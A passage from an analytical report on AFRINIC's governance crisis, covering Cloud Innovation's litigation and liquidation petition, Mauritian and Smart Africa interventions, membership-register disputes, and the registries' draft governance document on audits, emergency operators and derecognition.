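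At both registries, an organised slate lost to candidates who also had organised support. APNIC's four winners had ties to national registries with many votes, and a group of governments backed AFRINIC's winners. Independent candidates without such backing, including the two Australians on Kloppenborg's list, did poorly.

### Money, lawsuits and letters

The rules for the September election protect members against forgery but don't prevent them from selling their votes. In a 2024 court document, the chief executive of an AFRINIC member company swore that someone working for Lu had offered to pay him for the use of his account in later board elections. The Internet Governance Project goes further than this one man's testimony and asserts that the NRS "sometimes" bought votes at both AFRINIC and APNIC, but it doesn't set out its evidence.

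If a member willingly hands over its account, its contacts won't object and the published list will look correct. APNIC's login has the same limit. Only a member's main contact can appoint a proxy there, after proving their identity, but APNIC can't see why the contact did so. According to APNIC's *2026 EC Election Transparency Statement* (2026), someone complained in 2026 that a third party was improperly obtaining proxies, and the committee that oversees candidates decided this was outside its remit.

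In May 2023, AFRINIC had also accused the NRS of giving members misleading information about a board election that year, when none was scheduled.

Lu has meanwhile sued two publishers over what they wrote about him. In 2024 he successfully sued The Daily Telegraph for libel over an article about Cloud Innovation's dispute with AFRINIC. The article claimed, among other things, that he was trying to orchestrate the registry's collapse. In April 2025 he sued The Cape Independent, a South African website that had accused him of trying to take control of AFRINIC. Both publishers took their articles down.

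He also sued Noah Maina and Brian Longwe, who had both spoken publicly about AFRINIC's elections. Maina was secretary general of TISPA, the association that tried to delay the June vote, and Longwe was an Internet executive who had founded a service provider. In July 2025, Cloud Innovation sent cease-and-desist letters to people who had posted links to an article about the dispute on Medium, a blogging site. According to the American technology site Techdirt, the letters fitted the pattern of strategic lawsuits against public participation, which are meant to silence critics through the cost of a legal defence.

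The Telegraph case doesn't fit that description well, because Lu won it against a national newspaper that could afford lawyers. It is also a good reason not to repeat claims about his motives as fact. The letters are more troubling, because they went to people who had only shared a link. They have little to gain from a legal fight and will probably delete the post, whether or not the article was accurate. Voters then hear less about the candidates and their backers, which is similar to the effect of the threatened injunctions at APNIC.

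Lu's side says it is the one being shut out. The NRS complained that the suspension in June 2025 had prevented hundreds of address holders from voting, according to BTW Media (2025). In 2024, the NRS accused APNIC of treating candidates unequally. A member replied, in the thread *Thank you to APNIC for making the necessary amendments to the election*, that the supposed restrictions were criteria that applied to everyone, and that an overwhelming share of the votes cast had favoured the changes. This reply answers the charge that APNIC's management imposed the rules. It is a weaker answer to the charge of exclusion, because a majority can adopt criteria, such as a ban on several directors from the same company, that apply to everyone but mainly affect one group.

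## The petition to dissolve AFRINIC and the moves by states, July 2025 to December 2026

About two weeks after Dabee annulled the June election, Cloud Innovation asked the Bankruptcy Division of the Supreme Court of Mauritius to wind up AFRINIC. AFRINIC told members in its *Communiqué* on the petition (case SC/COM/PET/000508/2025) that Cloud Innovation wanted a liquidator of its own choice. AFRINIC had until 24 July 2025 to appear and state its position. Dabee continued to prepare a second election, because the petition alone did not change the court's order that he produce a board.

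### Cloud Innovation's case for a handover

*Cloud Innovation calls for AFRINIC wind-up after ‘impossible’ election standards* (Durston, 2025), written for BTW Media, reprints the statement of 11 July in which Cloud Innovation gave its public reasons. Citing the annulled election, the company argued that if a single disputed vote could cancel a whole ballot, nobody could ever elect a board at AFRINIC. ICANN had also warned that it might withdraw its recognition, and the company argued that other Internet bodies would therefore not accept a board elected in such conditions. It said that an abrupt derecognition would be chaotic, whereas a court could dissolve AFRINIC in an orderly way and keep its services running until a reformed registry or temporary custodians took over. The company said it had reached this view reluctantly.

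Cloud Innovation also urged ICANN and the NRO to name a successor immediately, according to Blue Tech Wave Media's (BTW Media's) *Cloud Innovation calls for ‘Immediate designation of a successor RIR’*. The petition was Cloud Innovation's own, although the article describes the liquidation as the Mauritian government's idea.

The argument about elections was weak even in July. ISPA had reported several false documents, and Dabee himself had written of suspicions about powers of attorney used by "some voters". Two months later, members filled all eight elected seats, although the company had called this impossible.

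The fear of a disorderly collapse was better founded, since ICP-2 designates no successor to a failed registry. But a Mauritian court couldn't appoint one either, because only ICANN can recognise a registry. The court could make a liquidator hand over AFRINIC's records, but a supervised handover also needed ICANN's cooperation, and ICANN opposed the petition.

### What a liquidator could sell

A liquidator sells a company's assets to pay its creditors, and normally also takes over its lawsuits and decides which claims against it to accept. At AFRINIC those would include Cloud Innovation's claims for $1.8 billion and $80 million, and the contract dispute over its 6.3 million addresses. AFRINIC understandably objected to a liquidator whom its main opponent had picked, even though a liquidator has duties to the court and to all the creditors.

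The central legal question is whether AFRINIC's unallocated addresses and database are assets, as its cash and equipment plainly are. In September 2021 its pool contained 6.9 million unused addresses. At about $10 an address, the price of large blocks in February 2026, a pool of that size would be worth $69 million, more than three times the cash AFRINIC held that spring.

The pool is arguably property, since AFRINIC controls it, buyers pay for addresses and lenders accept them as collateral. In 2021 Cloud Innovation asked a judge to seize the pool, and the judge refused. The request assumed that the pool belonged to AFRINIC, because a claimant can ordinarily seize only the defendant's property.

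ICANN (2025) took the opposite view in an open letter to Dabee and the Mauritian technology minister on 16 July. Kurt Lindqvist, its chief executive, wrote that the addresses "are not assets of AFRINIC (nor any other RIR)". He argued that a registry holds them in a position of public trust, that it is valuable because it distributes them under its region's policies, and that it may not use that role to benefit one creditor or member. He added that Dabee had confirmed he understood this in a telephone call in May. AFRINIC's own policy calls IPv6 address space a public resource.

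This argument is weaker for the database. AFRINIC's staff compiled the records and keep them on the company's systems, so a liquidator would probably have a stronger claim to the database than to the numbers listed in it. A buyer would not acquire ICANN's recognition, but anyone who controlled the only current copy of the data could delay a transfer to a new registry. ICANN had asked Dabee about AFRINIC's backups on 25 June and about escrow, the deposit of a copy with a neutral third party, on 3 July. It did not have a full answer to either question by mid-July.

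ISPA (2025) warned that a winding-up might tie up the unassigned pool in litigation. African operators would then have to lease addresses from brokers, which would raise the cost of connecting new users. This could happen before any court settled the dispute, even if ICANN's view of the law eventually prevailed.

### ICANN becomes a party

Cloud Innovation had presented its petition as consistent with ICANN's warnings. Lindqvist rejected this outright in his July letter, because ICANN wanted a fair election and thought one was still possible. He called the petition the latest effort by a single member to gain control of AFRINIC for its own commercial interests. He also feared that someone who had collected broad powers of attorney might gain control less visibly, by also using them for the many decisions members make besides elections.

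Lindqvist's claim about motive is an allegation by an opponent of the petition. Cloud Innovation clearly has a large financial interest in who runs the registry, but the court can judge whether AFRINIC should be dissolved without deciding why the company petitioned for it.

On 14 May 2026 the court allowed ICANN to join the case as a party (AFRINIC, 2026). Eleven months earlier, another application by ICANN had failed because a judge thought it lacked standing to challenge the nomination committee. ICANN, whose recognition any successor to AFRINIC would need, can now argue directly against dissolution. CircleID's *The Cavalry Has Finally Arrived*, an opinion piece that welcomed the order, argues that a registry may be a local company in law but performs a function on which the whole system of Internet numbers depends. The court has agreed to hear that argument but has not yet accepted it.

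The court also made an interim order against Cloud Innovation that day. According to AFRINIC, Larus had published a statement that the Supreme Court had authorised the leasing of AFRINIC's addresses. The court had not done so, and it has not ruled that leasing is forbidden.

### The petition lapses and returns

The petition then seems to have lapsed when Cloud Innovation's lawyer missed a hearing, probably after ICANN had become a party in May. *The February Case That Could End Africa's Internet Registry*, a November 2026 CircleID article by Emmanuel Vitus, reports that the court reinstated the petition after the lawyer explained the absence. AFRINIC and ICANN both objected.

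Vitus expects the court to take up the case in February 2027. He bases this on an interview with an unnamed Supreme Court judge who knows the case and on other unnamed sources in Mauritius, and he acknowledges that no published order he reviewed sets a date. The court's case list for 2 November 2026 includes the petition, which is good evidence that it is still pending. The February date is best treated as a forecast, particularly because so many dates in this dispute have slipped.

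### The government of Mauritius intervenes

On 18 July 2025, a week after Cloud Innovation announced its plan, the prime minister, Navinchandra Ramgoolam, designated AFRINIC a "declared company" under section 230 of the Companies Act, which permits an investigation of a company's affairs in the public interest. *AfriNIC news* (Woodcock, 2025) reposted the official notice. Ramgoolam cited his doubts about how the receivership began, the petition, the failure of two successive receivers to hold an election on time and the damage to Mauritius's reputation. He also wrote that AFRINIC had issued no new addresses to the continent since November 2024. He told the Registrar of Companies to have an inspector investigate.

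AFRINIC's *Communiqué to Members and Stakeholders* (2025) welcomed the decision four days later, even though Dabee, then in charge of the company, was one of the two receivers Ramgoolam had faulted. The decision was attractive because, according to ISPA's *July 2025 AFRINIC crisis meeting* (2025), nobody could wind up a declared company while the inspector was at work.

The Registrar was an awkward choice to arrange the inquiry. In June a judge had blamed her office for Cloud Innovation's mistaken entry in the company record. She now had to commission an investigation into events in which her office had played a part, and decide what form the report would take. The inspector also had to examine how AFRINIC came to be in receivership, which meant reviewing a court order that an appeal had left in place.

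The inspector was a judge, Ohsan-Bellepeau. BTW Media reports that the Supreme Court stopped the inquiry with an injunction and held that it breached Part XV of the Companies Act. The outlet presents this as the courts defending themselves against the executive. In another article, it complains that the receiver, Dabee, stayed in power with government backing while officials ignored the court's directive. But an order against an inspection does not remove a receiver, and Dabee owed his position to the same court. BTW Media belongs to Lu's company Larus, so its account of the court's reasoning needs some caution.

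The designation was still in force in early 2026, despite the inquiry's difficulties. It gave AFRINIC time but did not resolve the petition, and the court later admitted ICANN as a party to the case.

### Smart Africa's plan for a continental council

Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments, had been working on a broader response. It held a meeting of technology ministers, with Mauritius's government among them, on the day Ramgoolam issued his notice. According to the alliance's own account in TechAfrica News' *Smart Africa Calls for Coordinated Continental Action to Protect Africa’s Digital Sovereignty*, it set up a committee, with help from international lawyers, to propose reforms and draft a transitional legal framework in case AFRINIC could not continue. The alliance also credited Mauritius with averting an immediate liquidation.

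The main proposal is a Council of African Internet Governance Authorities, or CAIGA. Critics object that it would put state regulators above AFRINIC, which its members are supposed to govern. ICANN has an agreement with Smart Africa, and Internet Governance Project's *ICANN fosters some not so smart ideas for AFRINIC* (2025) criticises ICANN for encouraging the plan. In a November 2025 headline, BTW Media accused Lindqvist of funding "a state-led power grab".

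BTW Media's owner would have reason to oppose any stronger supervisor, whether states or members controlled it. The Internet Governance Project is not a party to the lawsuits, so its criticism is harder to discount, though it has long favoured private governance of the Internet over government control. It also disputes the claim that Smart Africa saved AFRINIC by backing candidates in the September 2025 election. An association of African Internet providers endorsed eight candidates, and all eight won. Smart Africa's list differed by one name, and that candidate, the one closest to the alliance, lost. Members evidently felt free to reject him, which counts against the idea that Smart Africa already controlled the vote.

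There is a reasonable case for giving governments some role. In July 2025 AFRINIC had no board, ICANN could threaten it but not run it, and a government was able to act within days. A transitional framework would also fill a gap in ICP-2. But governments don't need a permanent council of regulators to respond quickly or to fill that gap. They could agree to protect a registry's bank accounts or keep its database online in an emergency without gaining a say over address policy or who sits on the board.

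ICANN is in an uncomfortable position because it recognises registries under a policy that requires them to be independent. It warned AFRINIC's members in 2025 about capture by private interests, but a council of regulators with authority over the registry could also compromise AFRINIC's independence, for example if AFRINIC had to decide whether a state-owned operator had broken the rules.

### Who counts as a member of the company

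While governments debated who should oversee AFRINIC, Cloud Innovation was still trying to establish that it was legally a member of the company. Nobody disputes that Cloud Innovation belongs on AFRINIC's list of resource members. But as a Mauritian company, AFRINIC must also keep a register of members under section 91 of the Companies Act, with matching entries in the Registrar's public records. Under AFRINIC's bylaws, only directors can be members in this legal sense.

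In its petition of May 2021, Cloud Innovation had asked the court to change the register. *Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC dispute membership entry on Mauritius register* (Nkosi, 2026) describes the orders that followed, and Blue Tech Wave Media reports how the membership entry appeared and then disappeared in May 2026. The table combines the two accounts.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 April 2025 | The court makes its first order in the 2021 petition |
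| 10 June 2025 | Dabee promises in writing to correct AFRINIC's records within 15 days |
| 11 June 2025 | The court varies the April order and directs AFRINIC to add Cloud Innovation as a member under section 91 |
| 19 June 2025 | In an oral ruling, the court describes Cloud Innovation as simply a resource member |
| 9 May 2026 | AFRINIC suggests that the June order concerned its list of address holders |
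| 13 May 2026 | Cloud Innovation's name appears in the company record |
| 22 May 2026 | The name has gone, and Cloud Innovation later returns to court |
| 2 October 2026 | Cloud Innovation files a request to have the June order carried out |
| 9 October 2026 | The court certifies the outcome of the 2025 proceedings, and the name appears again |
| 29 October 2026 | Dabee demands that the Registrar remove it |

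Cloud Innovation argues that the order of 11 June 2025 was final and binds AFRINIC, its receiver and the Registrar. It says the oral ruling eight days later dealt with a different mistake, the company's earlier listing as a "Registered Member", which is the class for directors. In CircleID's *AFRINIC, Member Rights and Executive Interference*, Lu accepts that this listing was wrong and gave the company no seat on the board, but maintains that correcting the class did not end the company's membership. AFRINIC reads the April and June orders together with the oral ruling and concludes that Cloud Innovation is only a resource member.

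Cloud Innovation has the stronger argument on the wording of the June order, as the company has transcribed it. The order refers to section 91 and also directs the Registrar of Companies to make matching entries. The Registrar doesn't keep AFRINIC's list of address holders, so AFRINIC's May 2026 reading is hard to reconcile with the text. AFRINIC has a better argument from its bylaws, which provide for only one class of member under the Companies Act. Lu agrees that his company isn't in that class, so it is unclear what sort of member the order created.

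Only the court can resolve this, and AFRINIC said in May that it was considering asking the court to clarify the order. But in October Dabee served a legal notice on the Registrar and sent copies to the prime minister, the technology minister, the attorney general and the State Law Office. It is fair of Lu to complain that a receiver should take such a question back to the judges who appointed him, whatever the merits of the entry.

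*Cloud Innovation says Mauritius register lists it as AFRINIC member* (Williams, 2026) describes an official extract of 28 October that lists Cloud Innovation as a member of AFRINIC, with an amount of zero rupees. Cloud Innovation links the entry to members' powers to vote on the accounts and appoint auditors, but resource members already vote on those matters. The entry would matter more for rights the Companies Act gives members directly. ICANN observed in July 2025 that Cloud Innovation was the only resource member in AFRINIC's company record. If the other entries belong to the eight elected directors, Cloud Innovation would be one of nine members with those rights, and about 2,400 other address holders would have none of them.

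Lu also argues that AFRINIC can't deny his company's membership and still rely on the receivership, because Cloud Innovation used its rights as a member to ask for a receiver, who then organised the election that produced the present board. The judge in 2023 accepted that Cloud Innovation could apply, but a court can allow one kind of application without deciding that the applicant is a member for every other purpose.

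CircleID's *Who Still Governs Africa’s Internet Resources*, also by Vitus, asks AFRINIC's board to explain who authorised the new entry after AFRINIC had given assurances that the name was gone. It also questions Dabee's impartiality because of his acknowledged directorship at AAA Global Services, a management company. But Dabee's recent decisions don't suggest that he favours Cloud Innovation, since he has demanded the removal of its name and approved allocations that it opposes.

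### AFRINIC at the end of 2026

AFRINIC has had both a board and a receiver since the September 2025 election. The receiver, Dabee, applied on 8 October 2025 to end the receivership, according to his joint statement with AFRINIC's directors. Cloud Innovation objected and called for another receiver. The court had heard the application by early 2026 but had not ruled. Dabee was still acting as receiver when he wrote to the Registrar that October.

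The registry is issuing addresses again. AFRINIC's board told members in early 2026 that Dabee had been approving requests from network operators, universities, companies and Internet exchange points, where networks connect to each other. Cloud Innovation told the court that he had no authority to do this and applied for an injunction to stop it. His job as receiver was narrow, but it included preserving the value of AFRINIC's business, which would be difficult if the registry refused all requests.

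Opponents have also asked the Supreme Court to invalidate the directors' appointments. BTW Media, which complains that the board has passed "controversial policies" in the meantime, reports that they cite nine grounds. Cloud Innovation has objected to any change in the bylaws, though AFRINIC has since produced a draft constitution. The directors say that the lawsuits have cost millions of dollars in legal fees and are delaying lower membership fees, training and research. When they wrote this, auditors were still examining accounts from past years.

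Transfer rules remain a particular source of conflict because they affect what a large holder can do with its addresses. According to AFRINIC's list of cases, Cloud Innovation sought an injunction over the registry's transfer policy in June 2021 and withdrew the application in January 2022. In November 2026, Lu again attacked the registry's transfer restrictions as an obstacle to holders' commercial rights.

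Ordinary policy work has resumed. ISPA hosted AFRINIC's 38th public policy meeting in Cape Town in November 2026. Tredger (2026), in *AFRINIC shapes Africa's connectivity blueprint in Cape Town*, reports that operators, regulators and technical experts attended. AFRINIC had put six draft policies on the agenda, covering address management, transparency and the policy process. The registry again has a quorate board, which can ratify what such a meeting agrees. The board was also recruiting a permanent chief executive to fill the post Kayihura left in November 2022.

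## What kept the registries working, and the rules written since

AFRINIC, the African registry, went more than three years without a working board, but its register stayed online and operators elsewhere kept relying on it. The people who kept it running got little help from the written rules, which made no real provision for a registry without directors.

### The staff

AFRINIC's heads of department managed the company from June 2022 to September 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. While the board lacked a quorum, the heads consulted the remaining directors as individuals and a council of former board chairs. In 2025 the critical services were typically available more than 99.7 per cent of the time, which allows for about 26 hours of downtime a year. Staff handled 40,952 support requests and met their target of dealing with at least 90 per cent within 48 working hours. Two of the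 just over forty staff left that year.

These are AFRINIC's own figures, but operators around the world query its database constantly and would have noticed a long failure. Members also kept registering signed statements of which network may announce their IPv4 blocks. The number of blocks covered rose by 85 per cent in 2025, to 21,307. Members would have had little reason to do this if they had expected the registry to disappear.

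The staff could keep existing services going but could not make decisions that required a board. AFRINIC froze membership approvals from 21 September 2024 until June 2025 and activated no new members in the first five months of 2025. It issued 10,496 addresses in the first quarter of 2025, although the prime minister of Mauritius wrote that July that it had issued none since November 2024. With no approved budget and a hiring freeze, AFRINIC also made little progress on a new member portal, begun in 2019, even though the old one had reached the end of its working life. Public policy meetings stopped for more than three years. When they resumed online in December 2025, a November 2021 proposal for a dashboard showing members whether they complied with policy was still waiting for the board.

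### A stability fund that needed a board

The registries agreed in 2013 to help each other in an emergency, and later set up a joint stability fund. The initial pledges came to just over $2.1 million, according to the NRO's *Joint RIR Stability Fund Established*. Each registry keeps its share in its own reserves until a registry needs it. As of October 2022, the pledges totaled $2.65 million, according to the NRO's *Joint RIR Stability Fund*: about $1.25 million from APNIC, €1 million from RIPE NCC, $250,000 from ARIN, and $100,000 each from LACNIC and AFRINIC. The other four registries' pledges would have covered about six months of AFRINIC's 2025 operating costs.

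An affected registry can receive money only if its board makes a formal request and the NRO's Executive Council, on which the heads of the registries sit, approves it unanimously. The terms in ARIN (2015) also call for a detailed financial statement and a recovery plan. Each registry then makes its own decision about transferring money, and the registries' finance chiefs control how the recipient spends it.

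When a court froze AFRINIC's accounts in July 2021, some people on APNIC's mailing list worried that APNIC might have to pay AFRINIC's debts. Smith (2021), APNIC's communications director, replied that the fund does not guarantee anyone's debts and that no registry can take over another's role on its own initiative. Smith treated a request to the fund as hypothetical, as did RIPE NCC's *Statement on Supporting the Internet Number Registry System*, which mentioned the fund as a form of support "should a formal request be submitted".

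The fund was badly suited to AFRINIC's crisis. From July 2022 AFRINIC had no board that could ask for help. It had one in 2021, but the freezing order might also have applied to any cash the other registries sent to its accounts. Help in kind, such as borrowed staff or servers, would have avoided the freezing order, and the fund's rules allow it.

Money was not AFRINIC's main shortage. It ended 2025 with $20.4 million in cash, nearly eight times the size of the whole fund. BTW Media's *ICP-2's financial stability test after AFRINIC* points out that a reserve is of no use without a valid board to authorise spending it. BTW Media is Lu's outlet and has an interest in stressing AFRINIC's internal failings, but it is right about this.

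The other registries mostly gave political support. In a joint statement, APNIC, ARIN, LACNIC and the RIPE NCC called the number of court cases "excessive" and said they believed the cases were meant to cause serious damage. They urged African members, civil society and governments to support AFRINIC. There is no sign that this statement, or their 2022 letter to the Mauritian government, changed the course of any lawsuit.

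### Lifting the freeze

The freeze on AFRINIC's accounts ended after twelve weeks, when the court voided the freezing order because Cloud Innovation had not properly authorised its attorney. According to its case list, AFRINIC had asked the court on 19 August 2021 to lift the freeze or limit it to a smaller sum. The court did not dispose of this request until eight weeks later, on the day it voided the order.

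By then AFRINIC had already had to turn to donors. The ruling also set no precedent against freezing a registry's accounts. A claimant with better paperwork could probably have kept the money frozen for longer.

### A receiver with a narrow mandate

The court order of 12 September 2023 gave the receiver six months to hold an election. Members elected the new board two years later, on 12 September 2025. An appeal suspended the receivership for more than a year in between. After the appeal failed, the court set a deadline of 15 December 2024 and then moved it to 30 June 2025. In February 2025 it replaced the receiver and ordered the new one to finish by 25 April. It later extended his deadline to 30 June and then to 30 September.

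Despite the delay, the receiver's narrow mandate protected both sides. A receiver with wider powers could have settled the contract dispute in favour of Cloud Innovation or cancelled its membership, without members or a judge deciding who was right. The receiver also appointed auditors to carry out the overdue audits of the 2022 to 2025 accounts.

The order worked less well at ending the receivership. Electing a board did not automatically end Dabee's appointment, so in October 2025 he had to ask the court to discharge him. He was still in office a year later. A mandate that expired a month after a valid election, unless a judge extended it, would have avoided this overlap.

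AFRINIC recorded $27,322 in fees to outside lawyers for 2024 and $877,929 for 2025. For most of 2024, nobody had clear authority to instruct its lawyers, so the low figure for that year probably means AFRINIC was barely defending itself.

### Annulling the vote

Dabee's decision to annul the June 2025 election delayed the new board by 81 days. The June election cost $932,000 and its replacement $111,000, together a fifth of AFRINIC's operating costs for the year. The June election had British barristers on its nomination committee and a day of in-person voting, which may explain much of the difference in cost.

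In September, 484 members voted, about a fifth of the membership. People had brought more than 800 purported powers of attorney to the June vote, so they could have outweighed all the votes that members cast for themselves in September. This supports the annulment, though it doesn't show how many of the powers of attorney were false. Some members who had given a genuine one may not have managed to vote in September.

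The second election also had better supervision. Cloud Innovation asked the Supreme Court in August to stop it. The judge refused and ordered Dabee to hold the vote under the supervision of Mauritius's Electoral Commissioner. A similar request from TISPA, the Tanzanian association of Internet providers, also failed. But Cloud Innovation still has two applications before the court to have the June results declared, according to AFRINIC's list. If either succeeded, there would be two sets of winners for the same seats.

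### Publishing the cases

By June 2026, AFRINIC's list of cases was numbered up to 95. The list takes little work to maintain and links to many of the court's orders, including ones that AFRINIC lost, so outsiders can check what both sides claim about the litigation. For example, in a communiqué, AFRINIC (2026) calls Cloud Innovation's suits "frivolous and vexatious" and refers readers to the list for details. But the list includes the injunction application that a judge declined to dismiss as an abuse of process.

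The list has small flaws, such as two entries numbered 92. Publishing the cases doesn't reduce how many there are, but without the list, people outside AFRINIC would find it very hard to measure the burden of the lawsuits.

### New election rules at APNIC and a draft constitution at AFRINIC

APNIC's members tightened their bylaws after the 2023 election. According to one member, an overwhelming share of the votes cast were in favour. The new rules prevent a company from having several of its people on the board as directors, and a committee now oversees candidates.

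The limit on directors makes it harder for one company to fill a board with its own staff, but a lobbying group can still endorse candidates from several unrelated companies. The committee also treated the 2026 complaint about proxies as outside its remit, and no bylaw can stop a candidate from threatening to seek an injunction.

AFRINIC has been slower to change its rules, partly because it had no board to propose changes. CircleID's opinion piece *AFRINIC's Constitution Is Africa's Next Internet Stress Test* argues that the 2026 draft constitution could bring lasting reform if it restrains outside interests, AFRINIC's leaders and its administrators. The draft's nomination rules only partly restrain the leaders, because directors could still choose committee members who share their views.

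A rule letting the remaining directors call an election would have removed one of the main obstacles after July 2022, though not the injunction that had originally stopped the election. The bylaws should also name a deputy who can instruct lawyers if the chief executive leaves.

Passing any of this may be difficult, because changes to the bylaws need a 75 per cent majority. If the 484 members who voted in September 2025 all voted again, the board would need 363 of them, and 122 could block the change.

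### The RIR Governance Document

ICP-2 sets out how ICANN recognises a registry but not how ICANN can remove one. The Address Supporting Organization Address Council (ASO AC), through which the regions advise ICANN on addresses, got the job of drafting a successor. The council consulted on 24 principles from 8 October to 6 December 2024. ASO AC (2026) counted 298 replies to the registries' questionnaire and 14 to ICANN's parallel consultation. The council published a first version of the successor in April 2025 and a second that August.

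Version 2 drew many objections, which the NRO's *RIR Governance Document Version 2 Consultation Community Input Report* summarises. Some commenters thought members would never reach the threshold for starting a removal, while others feared that a single large country or somebody with enough shell companies could reach it. One argued that a system based on good faith and unanimity among registries would provide "peer protection rather than accountability".

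The council delivered version 3 on 28 July 2026 (ARIN, *ASO AC Delivers Recommended Draft RIR Governance Document to NRO EC*, 2026) and published it on 1 September. The NRO's *Recommended Draft RIR Governance Document, Rationale Report, and Next Steps* leaves the NRO's Executive Council to decide on any further consultation or changes. At a meeting in March, a speaker for the council told ICANN's board that the aim was to finish before the end of the year (ICANN, 2026). ICP-2 remains in force until ICANN and the registries adopt the new document.

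Even after adoption, the existing registries would have three years to comply with any obligation that ICP-2 did not already contain, explicitly or implicitly. If they adopted the document in early 2027, some of its new duties would not bind AFRINIC until 2030.

### Audits, reviews and rehabilitation plans

The final draft of the NRO's *Governance Document for the Recognition, Operation, and Derecognition of Regional Internet Registries* would turn the tests for a new registry into permanent duties. Members must elect most of the board, and the board must keep effective control of the registry. No person or group of affiliated companies may have the power to control it. The registry must also regularly share its records and systems with an emergency operator, so that somebody else could run its services if necessary.

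The NRO's *RIR Governance Document Version 3* (2026) would have ICANN, or a firm it hires, audit every registry at least once every five years. Version 2 had set the interval at three years, but Version 3 explains that the drafters worried this would keep registries under audit almost continuously.

Between audits, a compliance review can examine whether a registry is meeting a particular duty. The registry itself can request one, as can at least three of the other four registries or a large enough group of members. ICANN then decides whether the problem is serious enough to justify a review. It can also start one on its own if it reasonably believes that a registry is breaking the rules.

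The drafters tried to stop opponents from tying a registry up in reviews. A group of members seeking a review must show that at least one of them has tried the registry's own procedures. If a registry passes review on an issue, or fixes the problem, nobody can raise that issue again for about a year. Each party may start at most two reviews of the same registry between audits, but it is unclear whether a second group of members would count as a new party.

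If a registry fails an audit or review, ICANN and the registries can draw up a rehabilitation plan with a timetable. ICANN later checks whether the registry has carried out the plan and publishes a report. In version 3, rehabilitation is compulsory before derecognition, because the drafters wanted derecognition to be a last resort.

### The emergency operator

A temporary emergency operator could take over all or part of a registry's services if the registry could no longer provide them adequately. The registry could call in the operator itself, for example after a natural disaster. Otherwise, ICANN and two-thirds of the other registries would have to agree. Version 2 had required unanimity, which some commenters thought would make inaction more likely.

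The emergency arrangement lasts up to 90 days, because the drafters did not want it to become the normal way of running a registry. But ICANN and the other registries can renew it, and the document does not limit how many times. The operator would provide services without replacing the board, which protects the region's control over its own policies. It also means the operator could not fix a problem like AFRINIC's lack of a board.

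### Removal and its thresholds

ICANN can remove a registry only with the support of at least two-thirds of the other four, so three must agree and any two can block removal. *Erstmals soll geregelt werden, wie ein RIR seine Anerkennung verliert*, a German trade report from Domain Brief, does the same calculation. ICANN makes the final decision and may refuse even if all four are in favour.

Removing a registry becomes harder if a second one is in trouble. To recognise a new registry, the document requires agreement from two-thirds of the registries that submit an assessment, but removal requires two-thirds of all the registries except the one concerned. If one of the four others had no board and submitted nothing, the remaining three would all have to agree to the removal.

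Any registry, ICANN or a group of members can propose removal. Under Version 2, members needed the support of 25 per cent of the membership or 2,000 members, whichever was lower, to seek either a removal or a special audit. Version 3 keeps that threshold for removal but lowers the one for reviews to 15 per cent or 1,000 members.

| Registry | Approximate members | Needed to propose removal, versions 2 and 3 | Needed to request a review, version 3 |
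|---|---|---|---|
| AFRINIC | 2,400 | 600 (25%) | 360 (15%) |
| APNIC | 9,700 | 2,000 (21%) | 1,000 (10%) |
| RIPE NCC | 20,000 | 2,000 (10%) | 1,000 (5%) |

AFRINIC's members would thus have to organise a much larger share of the membership than RIPE NCC's. The 600 needed for removal is more than the 484 who voted in September 2025. The NRO's *RIR Governance Document Version 2 Consultation Status Report May 2026* (2026) says that this threshold is deliberately high, and that a petition that falls short could still give ICANN or another registry a credible reason to act.

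A high threshold gives weaker protection against somebody who collects signatures on other people's behalf. The 800 powers of attorney from June 2025 would have been enough for a removal proposal if ICANN had accepted them as members' consent. Version 3 counts each legal entity once, however many votes it has, but it counts affiliated companies separately. Commenters had asked for a check on shell companies and for signatures from several countries, but the drafters added neither to the threshold. The remaining protection is that ICANN and three registries would still have to agree after a petition starts the process.

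### AFRINIC in 2022 under version 3

Suppose version 3 had been fully in force on 17 May 2022, when Larus obtained the interim order that stopped AFRINIC from electing directors.

| Step | Who could have started it | When it would have made sense | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance review | AFRINIC, three other registries, about 360 members or ICANN | From late May 2022 | AFRINIC could not carry out a plan that a court forbade |
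| Emergency operator | AFRINIC, or ICANN with three other registries | September 2024 | Needs a failure of services, not just of the board |
| Removal | Any registry, ICANN or about 600 members | After a failed rehabilitation plan, probably 2023 or later | AFRINIC would have to hand over its records |

A compliance review would have been the most useful step. AFRINIC's board could have requested one in May or June, while it still had a quorum. After that, ICANN or the other registries could have acted. The heads of those registries sent their joint letter to Mauritius less than two weeks after the Crystal Web order of 30 June, so they could evidently agree quickly. A public report on the board's loss of control might have put pressure on everyone involved, including AFRINIC's directors. But a rehabilitation plan would almost certainly have called for an election, which an injunction was blocking.

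The emergency operator would have been little use at first, because AFRINIC's staff kept the services running. They enrolled 132 new members in 2024, so they could evidently still issue addresses for part of that year. The freeze on new members that began that September was a clearer failure. An operator could have taken over only that task, but its appointment would have needed at least two renewals to last until June 2025. AFRINIC might also have had trouble calling in an operator, since it had no board or chief executive to decide. It will have a chief executive again from January 2027, according to a Domain Brief headline from August.

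None of this would have bound a Mauritian court. The document is neither a treaty nor a statute, and one commenter on version 2 argued that it would become valid only through a contract. If AFRINIC signed such a contract, a judge could hold it to its promises, but Cloud Innovation, Larus and Crystal Web would not be parties and could still ask for an injunction against AFRINIC. The document does put local law first in at least one respect, since a registry need not follow an address policy that would make it break the law.

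The court could have ordered AFRINIC not to hand over its database, but it would have found it much harder to stop ICANN, a Californian organisation, from recognising another registry. A recent copy of the records outside Mauritius would then have mattered more than the wording of the transition plan. In 2025 ICANN was still asking the receiver whether AFRINIC had placed such a copy with a neutral third party.

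A contract might also have helped ICANN in court. In June 2025 a judge ruled that ICANN lacked a sufficient legal interest to challenge AFRINIC's nomination committee. A signed agreement requiring fair governance would have strengthened ICANN's claim to such an interest, though the judge might still have rejected it.

### Immunity from suit and compulsory arbitration

AFRINIC has no immunity from suit, and a RIPE NCC member who criticised the registries' 2022 letter said that none of the other registries had international status either. Full immunity would have kept judges from freezing AFRINIC's accounts or suspending its elections, but it would conflict with version 3 of the draft, which requires every registry to give members, address holders and applicants an independent way to enforce their rights, through either the ordinary courts or an arbitrator. The outcome must be enforceable,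 and nobody can waive the courts' power to supervise interim measures.

ARIN's service agreement has an arbitration clause, in which the parties agree to let a private tribunal decide their disputes. When Amir Golestan's companies invoked it over the addresses they had obtained by fraud, the case ended in just over four months. Cloud Innovation filed its ordinary civil claim against AFRINIC in April 2022, and the court had not decided it more than four years later. The comparison somewhat overstates arbitration's advantage, because forged documents are easier to judge than a disputed contract.

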